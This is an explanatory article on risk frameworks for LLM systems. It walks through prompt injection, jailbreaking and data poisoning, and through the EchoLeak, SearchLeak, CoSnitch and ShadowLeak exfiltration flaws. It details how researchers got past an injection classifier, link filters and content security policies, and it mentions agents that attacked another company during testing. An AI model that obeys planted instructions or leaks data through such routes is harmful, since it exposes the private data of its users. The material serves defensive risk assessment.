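# Risk-based security frameworks for systems built on large language models

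## What links attackers, vulnerabilities, losses and countermeasures

A risk-based security framework is a method for deciding which weaknesses in a computer system deserve attention, and in what order. It connects potential attackers with the weaknesses they could use, the damage that would follow and the measures that could prevent it. Security engineers worked this way long before language models existed, and most of their vocabulary comes from standards for ordinary software and government information systems. Much of this carries over to systems built on large language models, except the assumption that software keeps its instructions apart from the data it processes. A language model receives both as a single stream of text.

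A large language model is a neural network that produces answers by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. The text it works from is called the prompt. In a finished product, the user writes part of the prompt and the developer writes another part, the system prompt, which holds standing instructions such as the product's purpose and limits. Many applications also search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Some applications also give the model tools for acting outside the conversation, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or running a program. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out. An agent is a system in which a model acts through such tools, often over many steps.

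*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats all of these as parts of the system, along with stored memories, monitoring and the people who operate it, and an attacker can enter through any of them.

### From attacker to loss

For example, an estate agency's staff might use an email assistant that summarises incoming mail, searches the mailbox and can send replies. An outsider emails the agency and hides an instruction to the assistant in the middle of the message, telling it to find the tenants' bank details and send them to a given address. If the assistant complies, the agency has disclosed private data. It will have to warn its tenants and perhaps compensate them, and some will leave.

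The outsider is the attacker and the message is the attack. The attack exploits a vulnerability, which is a weakness in the system. In this case, the model may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. The threat is the disclosure of private data, a harm that could also occur without an attack. The asset is what the agency values and the attack damages, here the confidentiality of the bank details. The loss is the resulting harm to finances, privacy and reputation. An attacker therefore carries out an attack that exploits a vulnerability, makes a threat real, damages an asset and causes a loss.

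These relations are old. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, start from owners, who value assets. Threat agents, the standard's term for attackers and other sources of harm, may value the same assets and seek to use them against the owner's interests. A threat is an adverse action by a threat agent on an asset. Vulnerabilities arise separately, from errors in design, construction or configuration. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, publish the standard as ISO/IEC 15408, and the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that the two 2022 versions do not differ in content. The first part of the standard reached its fifth edition in May 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), and its general model still includes a clause on assets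 and countermeasures.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws the chain from the other end. In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which dates from 2012, a threat source initiates a threat event, the event exploits a vulnerability, and this causes an adverse impact, which produces risk to the organisation. NIST attaches something to estimate at each link:

- the source's capability, intent and choice of target;
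- the likelihood that it will begin, and the likelihood that it will succeed;
- the severity of the vulnerability;
- the degree of the impact.

NIST places the vulnerability among existing countermeasures and "predisposing conditions", which are features of the setting that raise or lower the likelihood of harm. For example, a computer with no outside connection is less open to attack over a network. The Common Criteria give better guidance than NIST's model on whose losses count, but worse guidance on what an assessor has to find out.

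The Common Criteria list hackers, users who make mistakes, computer processes and accidents as sources of harm, and NIST adds equipment failures and natural disasters. NIST would have an assessor base estimates for a deliberate attacker on intent, capability and targeting, and estimates for an accident on historical evidence. The source of harm can also be internal, as in July 2026, when a developer's own agents attacked another company during testing.

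A countermeasure can break the chain at any link.

| Link | In the estate agency | A countermeasure at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker to attack | Anyone can write to the mailbox | Let the assistant read mail only from known senders |
| Attack to vulnerability | The model may take the planted sentence for an order | Screen incoming text, or train the model to disregard orders in mail |
| Vulnerability to threat | The assistant can write to any address | Require an employee's approval before mail goes to a new address |
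| Threat to asset | The mailbox contains bank details | Keep bank details where the assistant cannot search |
| Asset to loss | A thief can use the details for fraud | Detect the disclosure quickly and warn tenants and banks |

The countermeasures in the table don't have to work perfectly to be worth having. Under the Common Criteria, countering a threat can mean removing it or diminishing it, for instance by making an attack less likely to succeed or by restricting the attacker's opportunity. Screening the text and training the model work only when a model judges correctly, whereas the approval step works whenever ordinary software enforces it and the employee reads before clicking. Natanzi and Tang therefore recommend what they call deterministic controls wherever a developer can state the security property outside the model.

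The Common Criteria distinguish between sufficient and correct countermeasures. A countermeasure is sufficient if it would counter the threats when working as claimed, and correct if it does work as claimed. A line in the system prompt that tells the model to ignore all orders in emails would be sufficient, since a model that always obeyed it would be safe from the planted sentence. Whether the line is correct has to be tested, and much of the argument about defences for language models is about correctness in this sense.

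Attackers may respond to a countermeasure by waiting, choosing a different target, using more resources or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. An estimate of how well a countermeasure works therefore applies to particular attacker behaviour, and it can go out of date even if the system does not change.

Research on language models often uses a shorter chain. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) sorts ten kinds of attack by whether they occur during or after training, records whether each one damages the integrity of the model, the privacy of data or both, and then matches defences to attacks. This helps an engineer who is already worried about a particular attack and wants to know what might stop it. But the survey leaves out owners, the likelihood of attacks and the losses they cause. A reader can learn from it that a defence exists against embedding inversion,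 an attack that reconstructs a text from the numerical form in which a system stores it, but not whether a given company should spend money on that defence.

### Prompt injection and the weakness behind it

The sentence planted in the estate agency's mail is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because it arrives in content the system reads, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types the text into the conversation.

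Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give a formal description. An application has an instruction *s*ₜ, such as "summarise this email", and data *x*ₜ, the email itself. It joins the two into one prompt, *s*ₜ ⊕ *x*ₜ. The attacker has a different task in mind, with its own instruction *s*ₑ and data *x*ₑ, and uses some method *A* to work that task into the email:

*x̃* = *A*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₑ, *x*ₑ)

The model now receives *s*ₜ ⊕ *x̃*. If the attack succeeds, it carries out the attacker's task instead of the developer's. The fault lies in joining the two parts into one string, because the model is not bound to treat any part of that string as authoritative.

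The vulnerability is that models do not reliably separate instructions from data, and prompt injection is the attack that exploits it. Writers often confuse the two. Course notes from LMU, a university in Los Angeles, introduce the top-ten list from OWASP, a security non-profit, as a list of critical vulnerabilities, with prompt injection in first place. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal explain that models cannot tell authorised instructions from malicious ones, but call the attacks a vulnerability in the same sentence. Natanzi and Tang define the two terms separately, but then list direct injection and jailbreaks in a column of typical vulnerabilities.

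An organisation that records "prompt injection" as a vulnerability rather than an attack may mark it as fixed once a filter stops last month's injections. The underlying vulnerability remains, because the model still processes instructions and data as one text, and an injection with new wording may get through. Database engineers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field. They solved it with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately from the command. Developers of language-model systems have tried marking off untrusted text with delimiters, but Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal point out that delimiters cannot give the same guarantee, since the model still has the final say in how to interpret the text between them.

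Threats are also distinct from vulnerabilities. *Beyond Words* (2024), a study of language models in risk analysis, takes its definitions from Italy's National Security Authority: a threat exists whether or not anyone carries it out, and a vulnerability makes it easier to carry out. The estate agency already faced the threat of its tenants' data being disclosed before it bought an assistant, and the assistant added a vulnerability. A rating can apply to either, so readers have to check which. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review, scores the severity of threats on the assumption that the target system has the matching vulnerability, so a defender still has to establish whether it does.

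Jailbreaking, data poisoning and model extraction are the other attacks that come up most often. Jailbreaking gets a model to break its own safety rules, for example by producing content its developer trained it to refuse. It overlaps with prompt injection, and Natanzi and Tang treat it sometimes as a type of injection and sometimes as the goal of one. The user is typically the attacker in a jailbreak, working against the developer's rules, but the victim in an indirect injection.

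In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the model later makes errors of the attacker's choosing, often with no visible drop in its general accuracy. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a version that needs very little access. Some training sets are built from periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, so an attacker who can predict when a snapshot will happen can insert a false passage just beforehand and remove it just afterwards. The term also covers tampering with the documents that an application retrieves or with an agent's stored memories. A poisoned document can be deleted in a minute, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

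In model extraction, an attacker asks a model many questions and trains a substitute on the answers. The asset at risk is the developer's investment, and the model's users may not be harmed at all. Training data extraction is a different attack that recovers passages the model has memorised, such as a telephone number or a private email. The similar names make the two easy to confuse. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal exclude model stealing at the start of their survey, yet under the heading of data extraction they describe attacks that build a replica of the model.

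### Likelihood times impact

The usual formula is

risk = likelihood × impact

where the impact is the size of the loss if the harmful event happens. NIST is more cautious. It calls risk a function of likelihood and impact, and its model prescribes no algorithm for combining them. Multiplication is the natural choice when likelihood is a probability over a stated period and impact is a sum of money, because the product is then the expected loss.

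NIST divides likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. Suppose the estate agency estimates a 50% chance of receiving a message like the one above within a year, a 20% chance that the message works, and a loss of €100,000 if it does. (These figures are invented and assume at most one such incident a year.) The expected loss before countermeasures, called the inherent risk, is 0.5 × 0.2 × €100,000, or €10,000 a year. If an approval step lowers the chance of success to 5%, the remaining expected loss, called the residual risk, is €2,500 a year. If the agency instead moves the bank details out of the mailbox and so cuts the loss to €20,000, the residual risk is €2,000 a year. The agency can therefore use the same formula to compare a countermeasure that reduces likelihood with one that reduces impact.

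It also shows how little a security test may cover. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal, can inform the figure of one fifth, but it doesn't measure how often anyone will try or how much loss a success would cause. It also applies only to the attacks in the test, and a real attacker may use others.

A 1% chance of losing €1,000,000 has the same expected value as a certain loss of €10,000, but a small firm might not survive the larger loss. NIST allows an organisation to keep different kinds of impact apart and report risk as several values, which avoids some of the problems with using a single number. Many assessments score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The product may put risks in a sensible order, but it is not an expected loss, and there is no reason to think that a risk scored 8 is twice as large as one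 scored 4.

### The defender's cycle

A defender uses the chain repeatedly. The defender first identifies the assets, the possible attackers and the vulnerabilities. In the analysis step, the defender estimates the likelihood and impact of each risk, and in the evaluation step compares the results with what the owner is prepared to bear and decides what to deal with first. After treatment and testing, the defender begins again. NIST divides the same work into framing, assessing, responding and monitoring. Framing deserves more attention than it tends to get, because in this step an organisation writes down its assumptions and how much risk it will tolerate, before any particular result gives it a motive to adjust them.

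The estate agency can treat the risk in four ways. It can reduce the risk by adding an approval step. It can transfer part of the risk by buying insurance, though a payout would not restore the tenants' privacy. It can avoid the risk by removing the assistant's ability to send mail, or by not using an assistant. Or it can accept the risk. Acceptance is a legitimate choice, but under the Common Criteria the owners may be held responsible for it, so they should be able to defend a decision to expose the assets by showing that their countermeasures are sufficient and correct.

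Most published work on language models concerns reducing risk, and it tends to do so by lowering likelihood. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), for example, models countermeasures against a prompt-injection path as lowering exploitability while the impact stays fixed. Exploitability is the part of the widely used CVSS severity score that reflects how easily an attacker can use a weakness. This is a reasonable way to compare obstacles to an attack, but a countermeasure that only reduces the damage, such as moving the bank details, would show no benefit.

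Testing shows whether a countermeasure works as intended. Natanzi and Tang ask evaluators to state the asset being protected, the attacker's goal, the actions available to the attacker and the criterion for success in every evaluation. Without these details, a result is hard to use in real decisions, because a jailbreak that yields offensive text and an injection that sends an unauthorised email can each appear as one success in a table.

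Repeating the cycle matters more for language models than for most software. NIST warns that any risk assessment holds only for a time, because systems, threats and the organisation's own work all change. Natanzi and Tang observe that when a company rents a model, the supplier may also update it without notice, which can change an application's behaviour even though nobody has touched its code. Test results from before an update may not apply after it.

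### One model, two deployments

People often ask whether a model is secure. On its own the question has no good answer, because the loss depends on what surrounds the model. Natanzi and Tang make this explicit with what they call a deployment scenario:

*S* = (*M*, *C*, *D*, *T*, *A*, *H*)

*M* is the model, *C* the pipeline that assembles its prompt, *D* the data it can access, *T* its tools, *A* the authority people have delegated to it, and *H* the human oversight, including incident response. Suppose the estate agency uses the same model both behind a public page that answers questions about renting and in the email assistant.

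| Element | Public question-and-answer page | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same | The same |
| Context pipeline | System prompt and the visitor's question | System prompt, the employee's request and mail from anyone |
| Data | Published advice on renting | The agency's mailbox |
| Tools | None | Searching and sending mail |
| Authority | To answer questions | To read and write on the employee's behalf |
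| Human oversight | Staff read a sample of conversations | The employee sees the summary, but perhaps not each step |

A visitor to the public page can try to inject instructions, but only into his own conversation. He might get the model to write something embarrassing or reveal the system prompt, which does little harm if the prompt contains no secrets. He might also run up the agency's computing bill, but he can't reach another person's data. The planted email targets the same weakness in the same model, but there the model has an employee's authority over a mailbox full of private documents. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. In *Security Risks of Large Language Models*, Diaz Parra (2026) similarly concludes from the literature on businesses that technical threats become regulatory,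 operational and reputational risks once a company builds the model into its work.

The model still matters, because one that resisted injection better would lower the likelihood of harm in both deployments, and *M* does appear in the scenario. Natanzi and Tang argue that access to tools and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size does. This judgement is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it.

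To set priorities they propose a score:

*R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*)

*E* is exposure, or how many users, documents and channels can reach the system. *F* is feasibility, which covers the knowledge, access and money an attacker needs. *I* is impact. *D* is the maturity of the defences here, although it meant data in the scenario. *O* is observability, the organisation's ability to reconstruct an incident afterwards.

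Natanzi and Tang don't specify the form or weights of *f*, so the score can't be used to rank anything until someone chooses them, and that choice can reverse the order. For example, each factor could be rated from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for more risk, so that weak defences and poor records score high. The public page might receive 5 for exposure, 5 for feasibility, 2 for impact and 3 for each of the others. The assistant might receive 5 for impact and 3 for everything else. Adding the ratings gives the page 18 and the assistant 17, but counting impact twice changes the totals to 20 and 22, which puts the assistant first.

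Natanzi and Tang publish priorities for typical deployments. A public chatbot without tools is medium priority, because many people can reach it but it can do little outside the conversation. An agent for email, calendar and browsing is high priority. These labels seem right, and most engineers would probably agree with them, but they come from Natanzi and Tang's judgement about the combination of untrusted content, private data and external actions, not from a calculation using *f*. The score is better read as a checklist for assessors. NIST also leaves open how to combine the factors, and asks organisations to state their risk model and justify the values they assign, so that other experts can reach the same result from the same data. An organisation that adopted Natanzi and Tang's score would have to do the same, and preferably fix its weights before it knew which of its projects would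 be rated riskiest.

### Where to begin

A risk analysis can start from threats, from assets and impacts, or from vulnerabilities, and NIST recognises all three approaches. In work on language models, the common starting point is a catalogue of attacks, as in the survey by Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal. The assessor checks whether each attack could happen to the system being assessed. This brings in attacks the assessor would never have thought of, which is a real advantage given how quickly researchers invent them. It also produces long lists that mix serious risks with trivial ones. For example, the catalogue includes gradient leakage, which reconstructs training data from the signals that computers exchange while training a model together, but this attack is irrelevant to an estate agency that trains no models.

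*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (2025), a thesis from the University of Tartu, sets out the business and system assets of a language-model deployment with the security criteria for each, and maps threats, requirements and countermeasures onto them. An assessor who works this way knows from the outset what losses a failure would cause and can set aside threats that affect nothing of value. The weakness is that owners overlook assets. The agency will think of its tenants' bank details but may overlook its ability to send mail from an address that tenants trust, which would be very useful to a fraudster.

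In practice, an analysis needs both approaches. The Tartu thesis first reviewed 45 sources, from which it identified 13 classes of attack with 24 variants, and then modelled the assets. The estate agency should probably work in the reverse order. It would list what the assistant can read and do, decide which of these would do the most harm if a stranger controlled them, and then use the catalogue to see how a stranger might gain that control. If the catalogue includes an attack that affects nothing on the list, the agency should check whether the list is missing an asset before dismissing the attack.

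## EchoLeak: a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot followed from attacker to fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a real product much like the fictional estate agency's email assistant. It answers employees' questions by searching their employer's mail and documents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot disclose private data by sending an employee a single email. The group named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study that draws on public information. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities.

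### The attacker and the assets

Copilot is a retrieval-augmented system. Its sources include the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

The asset is the confidentiality of this material. An attack could disclose anything in the prompt, including earlier parts of the conversation, but not a document that Copilot hadn't retrieved. The loss could still be serious, because the planted instructions could tell the model to pick out the most sensitive item in the prompt, without the attacker needing to know what the company held.

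The attacker is an outsider who has no account at the company and no access to Copilot but can email one of its employees. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. However, the text planted in the email has no effect until the employee asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve it, so Reddy and Gujral assume the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally.

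A long email that covers many routine office subjects improves the attacker's odds. Search systems of this type commonly split documents into pieces and compare the meaning of each piece with the question, so such an email can match many questions. Aim Labs' test email was written this way, and Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. He gives no success rate, so the likelihood that one such email would work is unknown.

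### How the data got out

The underlying vulnerability was the model's failure to separate instructions from data. Copilot made it worse by placing external mail in the same prompt as internal documents. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", another case of a confused deputy, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The violation alone would not have disclosed anything to an outsider, because Copilot couldn't send email on its own and Microsoft had put several countermeasures in place. However, each countermeasure had a gap.

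A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. The researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to its human reader and never mentioning an AI. Business mail contains many legitimate requests, so a classifier can't block every sentence that makes one.

To get the private data out, the researchers then had Copilot write a web address on their own server with the data attached to the end. Anyone who opened the address would send them the data, because a server can log every address that visitors request. Copilot filtered external links out of its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It missed links with the address on a separate line, which Markdown also allows.

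The attack still needed a click at this point, so the researchers had Copilot write an image instead of a link, because browsers load images automatically. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which is a list of sites from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but several Microsoft services were, including one in Teams that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the private data in the address. The researchers had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation.

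| Countermeasure in January 2025 | Link in the chain | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only employees can use Copilot | Attacker to attack | Outsiders can put text in an employee's mailbox |
| Injection classifier | Attack to vulnerability | Missed instructions addressed to a person |
| Removal of external links | Vulnerability to threat | Missed links in a less common notation |
| Content security policy | Vulnerability to threat | Allowed a service that fetches other addresses |
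| References to the sources of an answer | Asset to loss | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

In Common Criteria terms, the classifier and the link filter were incorrect because they failed to do what Microsoft intended. The content security policy was correct but insufficient. The browser enforced it exactly, yet the data left through a service the policy allowed. More testing of the browser would not have revealed this flaw, which only appears when someone examines what each permitted service can do.

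### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, the software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, published a simple test for systems like Copilot. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from any system that combines three capabilities. Copilot had them all:

- **Access to private data.** Copilot could search mail, files and chats.
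- **Exposure to untrusted content.** Anyone could send text to the mailbox.
- **A way to send data out.** The browser loaded images through Teams.

The test requires no estimate of likelihood, and the remedy is clear, because removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft. Willison thinks that users who combine tools themselves should avoid having all three together. He is suspicious of products that claim to detect injections, and considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

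The way out is the hardest of the three to check. EchoLeak's route ran through the browser and Teams, neither of which is part of the model. An assessor who read a description of Copilot in January 2025 might well have concluded that it had no way out, because it couldn't send mail, a filter removed external links and the browser refused images from unknown sites. Willison calls the ways a tool could pass on stolen data almost limitless. An assessor should therefore assume that a way out exists until somebody has traced every outgoing request and shown otherwise.

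The test also covers only data theft. In a post on its own defences, Microsoft (2025) lists other harms from indirect injection, such as an assistant that sends fraudulent links to the victim's colleagues or runs an attacker's commands. An agent could do either without access to any private data. The test doesn't rank systems either, and most useful office assistants have all three capabilities. A company with ten such assistants still has to consider what data each one can read and how much harm a leak of that data would cause.

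### The repair and the proposals that followed

Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the overlooked notation from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of some answers. Willison observes that vendors usually respond to such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves. This is a sensible emergency measure, because a developer can check whether a link still appears far more easily than whether a model will ever follow an attacker's instructions. But the underlying vulnerability remains, and an attacker who finds another route can exploit it.

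Microsoft's post divides countermeasures into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Its example of a probabilistic countermeasure is Spotlighting, which marks external text, for instance by inserting a special character between the words, and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Like Natanzi and Tang, Microsoft prefers deterministic countermeasures where it can use them. EchoLeak shows how narrow their guarantee can be, because the link filter and the content security policy were both fixed rules, and the researchers got past them with cases the rules didn't cover.

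| Proposed countermeasure | Proposed by | Link in the chain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark external text and tell the model not to obey it | Reddy and Gujral; Microsoft | Attack to vulnerability | The model may obey it anyway |
| Leave external mail out of answers unless the employee asks for it | Reddy and Gujral | Attack to vulnerability | Copilot may miss relevant mail |
| Allow only approved addresses, and restrict what approved services can fetch | Reddy and Gujral | Vulnerability to threat | One overlooked service reopens the exit |
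| Ask the employee before an external action | Reddy and Gujral; Microsoft | Vulnerability to threat | People may approve without reading |
| Withhold labelled files from Copilot | Microsoft | Threat to asset | Somebody has to label the files |
| Monitor outgoing requests for private data | Reddy and Gujral | Asset to loss | The data may already have left |

Reddy and Gujral also publish a matrix of which countermeasures would stop which steps of the attack. They call it theoretical in the caption and say among their limitations that they ran no experiments, yet they define a tick as full coverage "in our tests". The matrix also conflicts with their text, where they say that EchoLeak fails by design if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. In the matrix, they mark limiting Copilot to internal sources by default as failing to stop zero-click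 theft. The text is more convincing, because an email that never reaches the prompt can't instruct the model.

Ravia believes that customers could not have prevented the attack before the repair, either through administrator settings or by changing user behaviour. Labels that keep sensitive files away from Copilot would presumably still have reduced the loss, since the model can't disclose a file it never receives. Organisations can apply such labels before anyone discovers the next flaw.

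### Two severity scores

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave it 7.5 (high). The public database GCVE (2025) lists both ratings.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Harm to confidentiality | High | High |
| Harm to integrity | Low | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
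| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

They agreed entirely about how easy the attack was. An attacker could carry it out over a network, without special conditions, privileges or any action by the user. They disagreed about scope (whether the damage extends beyond the authority responsible for the flawed component) and integrity (whether an attacker can alter data). Scope affects the score more, since under the CVSS formula, changing only the scope would raise NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, while changing only the integrity rating would raise it to 8.2.

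The GCVE entry lists the ratings without the reasons for them, but either view of scope is defensible. One can treat Copilot, the mail service and the file store as a single system under one authority, because all three belong to Microsoft 365 and Copilot reads only what the employee is allowed to read. Another defensible view is that Copilot is a separate component whose flaw exposes data that other services store and protect. The attacker influences what Copilot writes, which might justify Microsoft's "low" rating for integrity. Ravia claims a complete compromise of Copilot's data integrity, although the attack he describes reads private data without altering it.

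Scores for other Copilot flaws differ in the same way. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists an information-disclosure flaw at 7.5 with scope unchanged, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another at 9.3 with scope changed. The published descriptions are too short to show whether the flaws differed that much in severity. A company that deals with critical flaws before high ones should check the scope rating before using such a gap to set the order.

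### No known victims

EchoLeak caused no known loss. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw as fully mitigated and lists it as not exploited. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure, in an assessment that the GCVE entry includes. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

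This is good evidence, though not proof. A victim would have seen at most a broken image, and the email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so a company was unlikely to notice a theft on its own. Microsoft was in a much better position to look for thefts because the outgoing request passed through its own Teams service.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of attackers' methods turning prompt injection into actual data theft in a product, and Ravia writes of concrete damage. But both mean that the researchers' attack worked on the real Copilot. The claim that it was first needs some care, because Willison lists similar attacks on more than a dozen products going back to April 2023. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the assistant to a malicious source or could extract only limited data.

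A company would have very little data for estimating its expected loss from EchoLeak in the months before the repair. Aim Labs showed that the attack could succeed, but the number of attempts by real attackers is unknown, and the loss would depend on what Copilot retrieved. The GCVE entry includes a forecast from EPSS, which estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited within the next 30 days. The forecast for EchoLeak is about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of vulnerabilities. Such forecasts may help a company decide which of its own software to update first, but Copilot customers have no reason to act on this one because Microsoft repaired the service for all of them in 2025.

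### The same exit in 2026

In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis disclosed a similar flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that begins when an employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains search text that Copilot treats as instructions. Copilot then searches the employee's mail and writes an image address that includes what it found. Microsoft's countermeasure turned such images into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image. The content security policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed Bing, whose image search fetches outside addresses.

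All three parts of the trifecta were present again, and the way out was almost the same, with Bing in place of Teams. But the attacker's text arrived as if the employee had typed it, so keeping external mail out of Copilot's answers would not have helped. In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that when a flaw is reported, it also looks for variants. At least one variant of EchoLeak's way out remained or appeared after that. Varonis advises security teams to treat every permitted site that fetches web addresses for users as a possible way out. This would also have been good advice after EchoLeak.

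The severity scores differed again, and this time Microsoft's was lower. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD, although Microsoft also labelled the flaw critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reported that Microsoft counted the click as necessary user interaction, while NVD assumed that the attack needed no interaction. Varonis's account supports Microsoft's view that the click was necessary.

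Varonis found two other one-click flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes one of them, and SearchLeak reused its method of putting instructions in a link. *CoSnitch* (Varonis, August 2026) describes the other. According to UNU, the United Nations University, the researchers kept asking Copilot why it had blocked an action until its answers revealed how to get around the block. UNU gives the flaw's CVSS score as 8.8. Both attacks send private data to an outsider after a click on a link, so they fit the trifecta, at least broadly. VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* lists three more Copilot disclosure flaws with 2026 numbers, but gives only their general type, which isn't enough to tell whether they fit it too.

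This list does not show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors. Microsoft publishes entries for flaws in its online services even when customers do not need to act, which makes its flaws easier to count. Other vendors' assistants have had the same problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, in which a crafted email could make the agent send data from a connected Gmail account to an attacker. The request came from the agent's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have noticed it. The paper treats the case as a demonstration and reports no victims.

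SearchLeak was also a demonstration, and Varonis reports no attack on a customer. Yet OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the attack as directly causing harm through data theft. Anyone using that database to estimate how often such thefts happen would need to check each entry for an actual victim.

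## A university chatbot rated on sixteen factors

EchoLeak is a well-documented attack, but there is almost no data on attempts or losses. Organisations often lack such data when they assess a new system, so many rate risks by judgement on a fixed scale. In *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes*, Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues (2024) try this on a hypothetical university chatbot, using the Risk Rating Methodology, which OWASP designed for ordinary applications. An assessor scores sixteen factors from 0 to 9, averages the scores and looks up the result in a table. Prompt injection is rated High and training-data poisoning Medium, so Pankajakshan and colleagues suggest that a security team could deal with injection first.

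### The assistant and its weak points

The assistant answers questions about courses, university policies and administration. The university built it by further training, or fine-tuning, an open-source model on its own material. The assistant can also look things up in a knowledge base with two access levels. Students get answers from level 1 only. Level 2, for faculty and administrative staff, contains sensitive information such as income from students and the gender and race of students and staff.

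Pankajakshan and colleagues imagine a university that protects its chatbot as well as a small budget allows. A filter compares each prompt with a collection of past injections, but it can't recognise variations on them. The password policy is modest, and there is no second login step. Staff check the sources of training data by hand and test the data against a single benchmark for obvious bias and toxicity. The system logs what users do, but nobody analyses the logs for suspicious behaviour in real time.

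### From a scenario to sixteen scores

The assessment has three steps. The first, scenario analysis, produces the scores for the attacker. The assessor picks the attacker most likely to exploit the vulnerability and considers the worst case. For injection, the attacker is a student with good programming skills, or someone who has got past the login, and types malicious prompts out of curiosity or for academic gain. For poisoning, the attacker uploads a doctored version of a popular dataset to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and the university then trains on it.

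The second step, dependency mapping, lists the components that an attack depends on and uses them to score the vulnerability. The weak filter, weak passwords and the model's tendency to comply with requests all make injection easier, and nobody would notice an injection in the logs. Manual checks make it harder to get a poisoned dataset into the system, though the checkers can make mistakes.

Impact analysis, the third step, covers the technical damage and then the damage to the university as an organisation. The table shows all the scores. A higher score always means more risk, so the 8 for detection means the university is unlikely to notice the attack.

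| Group | Factor | Prompt injection | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill | 6 (network and programming skills) | 6 (the same) |
| | Motive | 4 (possible reward) | 4 (the same) |
| | Opportunity | 7 (some access or resources required) | 0 (full access or expensive resources required) |
| | Size of group | 6 (authenticated users) | 9 (anonymous internet users) |
| Vulnerability | Ease of discovery | 9 (automated tools available) | 3 (difficult) |
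| | Ease of exploitation | 5 (easy) | 3 (difficult) |
| | Awareness | 9 (public knowledge) | 1 (unknown) |
| | Detection | 8 (logged without review) | 8 (the same) |
| Technical impact | Confidentiality | 5 (extensive critical data disclosed) | 0 |
| | Integrity | 0 | 7 (extensive, seriously corrupt data) |
| | Availability | 0 | 0 |
| | Accountability | 7 (possibly traceable) | 9 (completely anonymous) |
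| Business impact | Financial damage | 7 (significant effect on annual profit) | 7 (the same) |
| | Reputation | 5 (loss of goodwill) | 9 (brand damage) |
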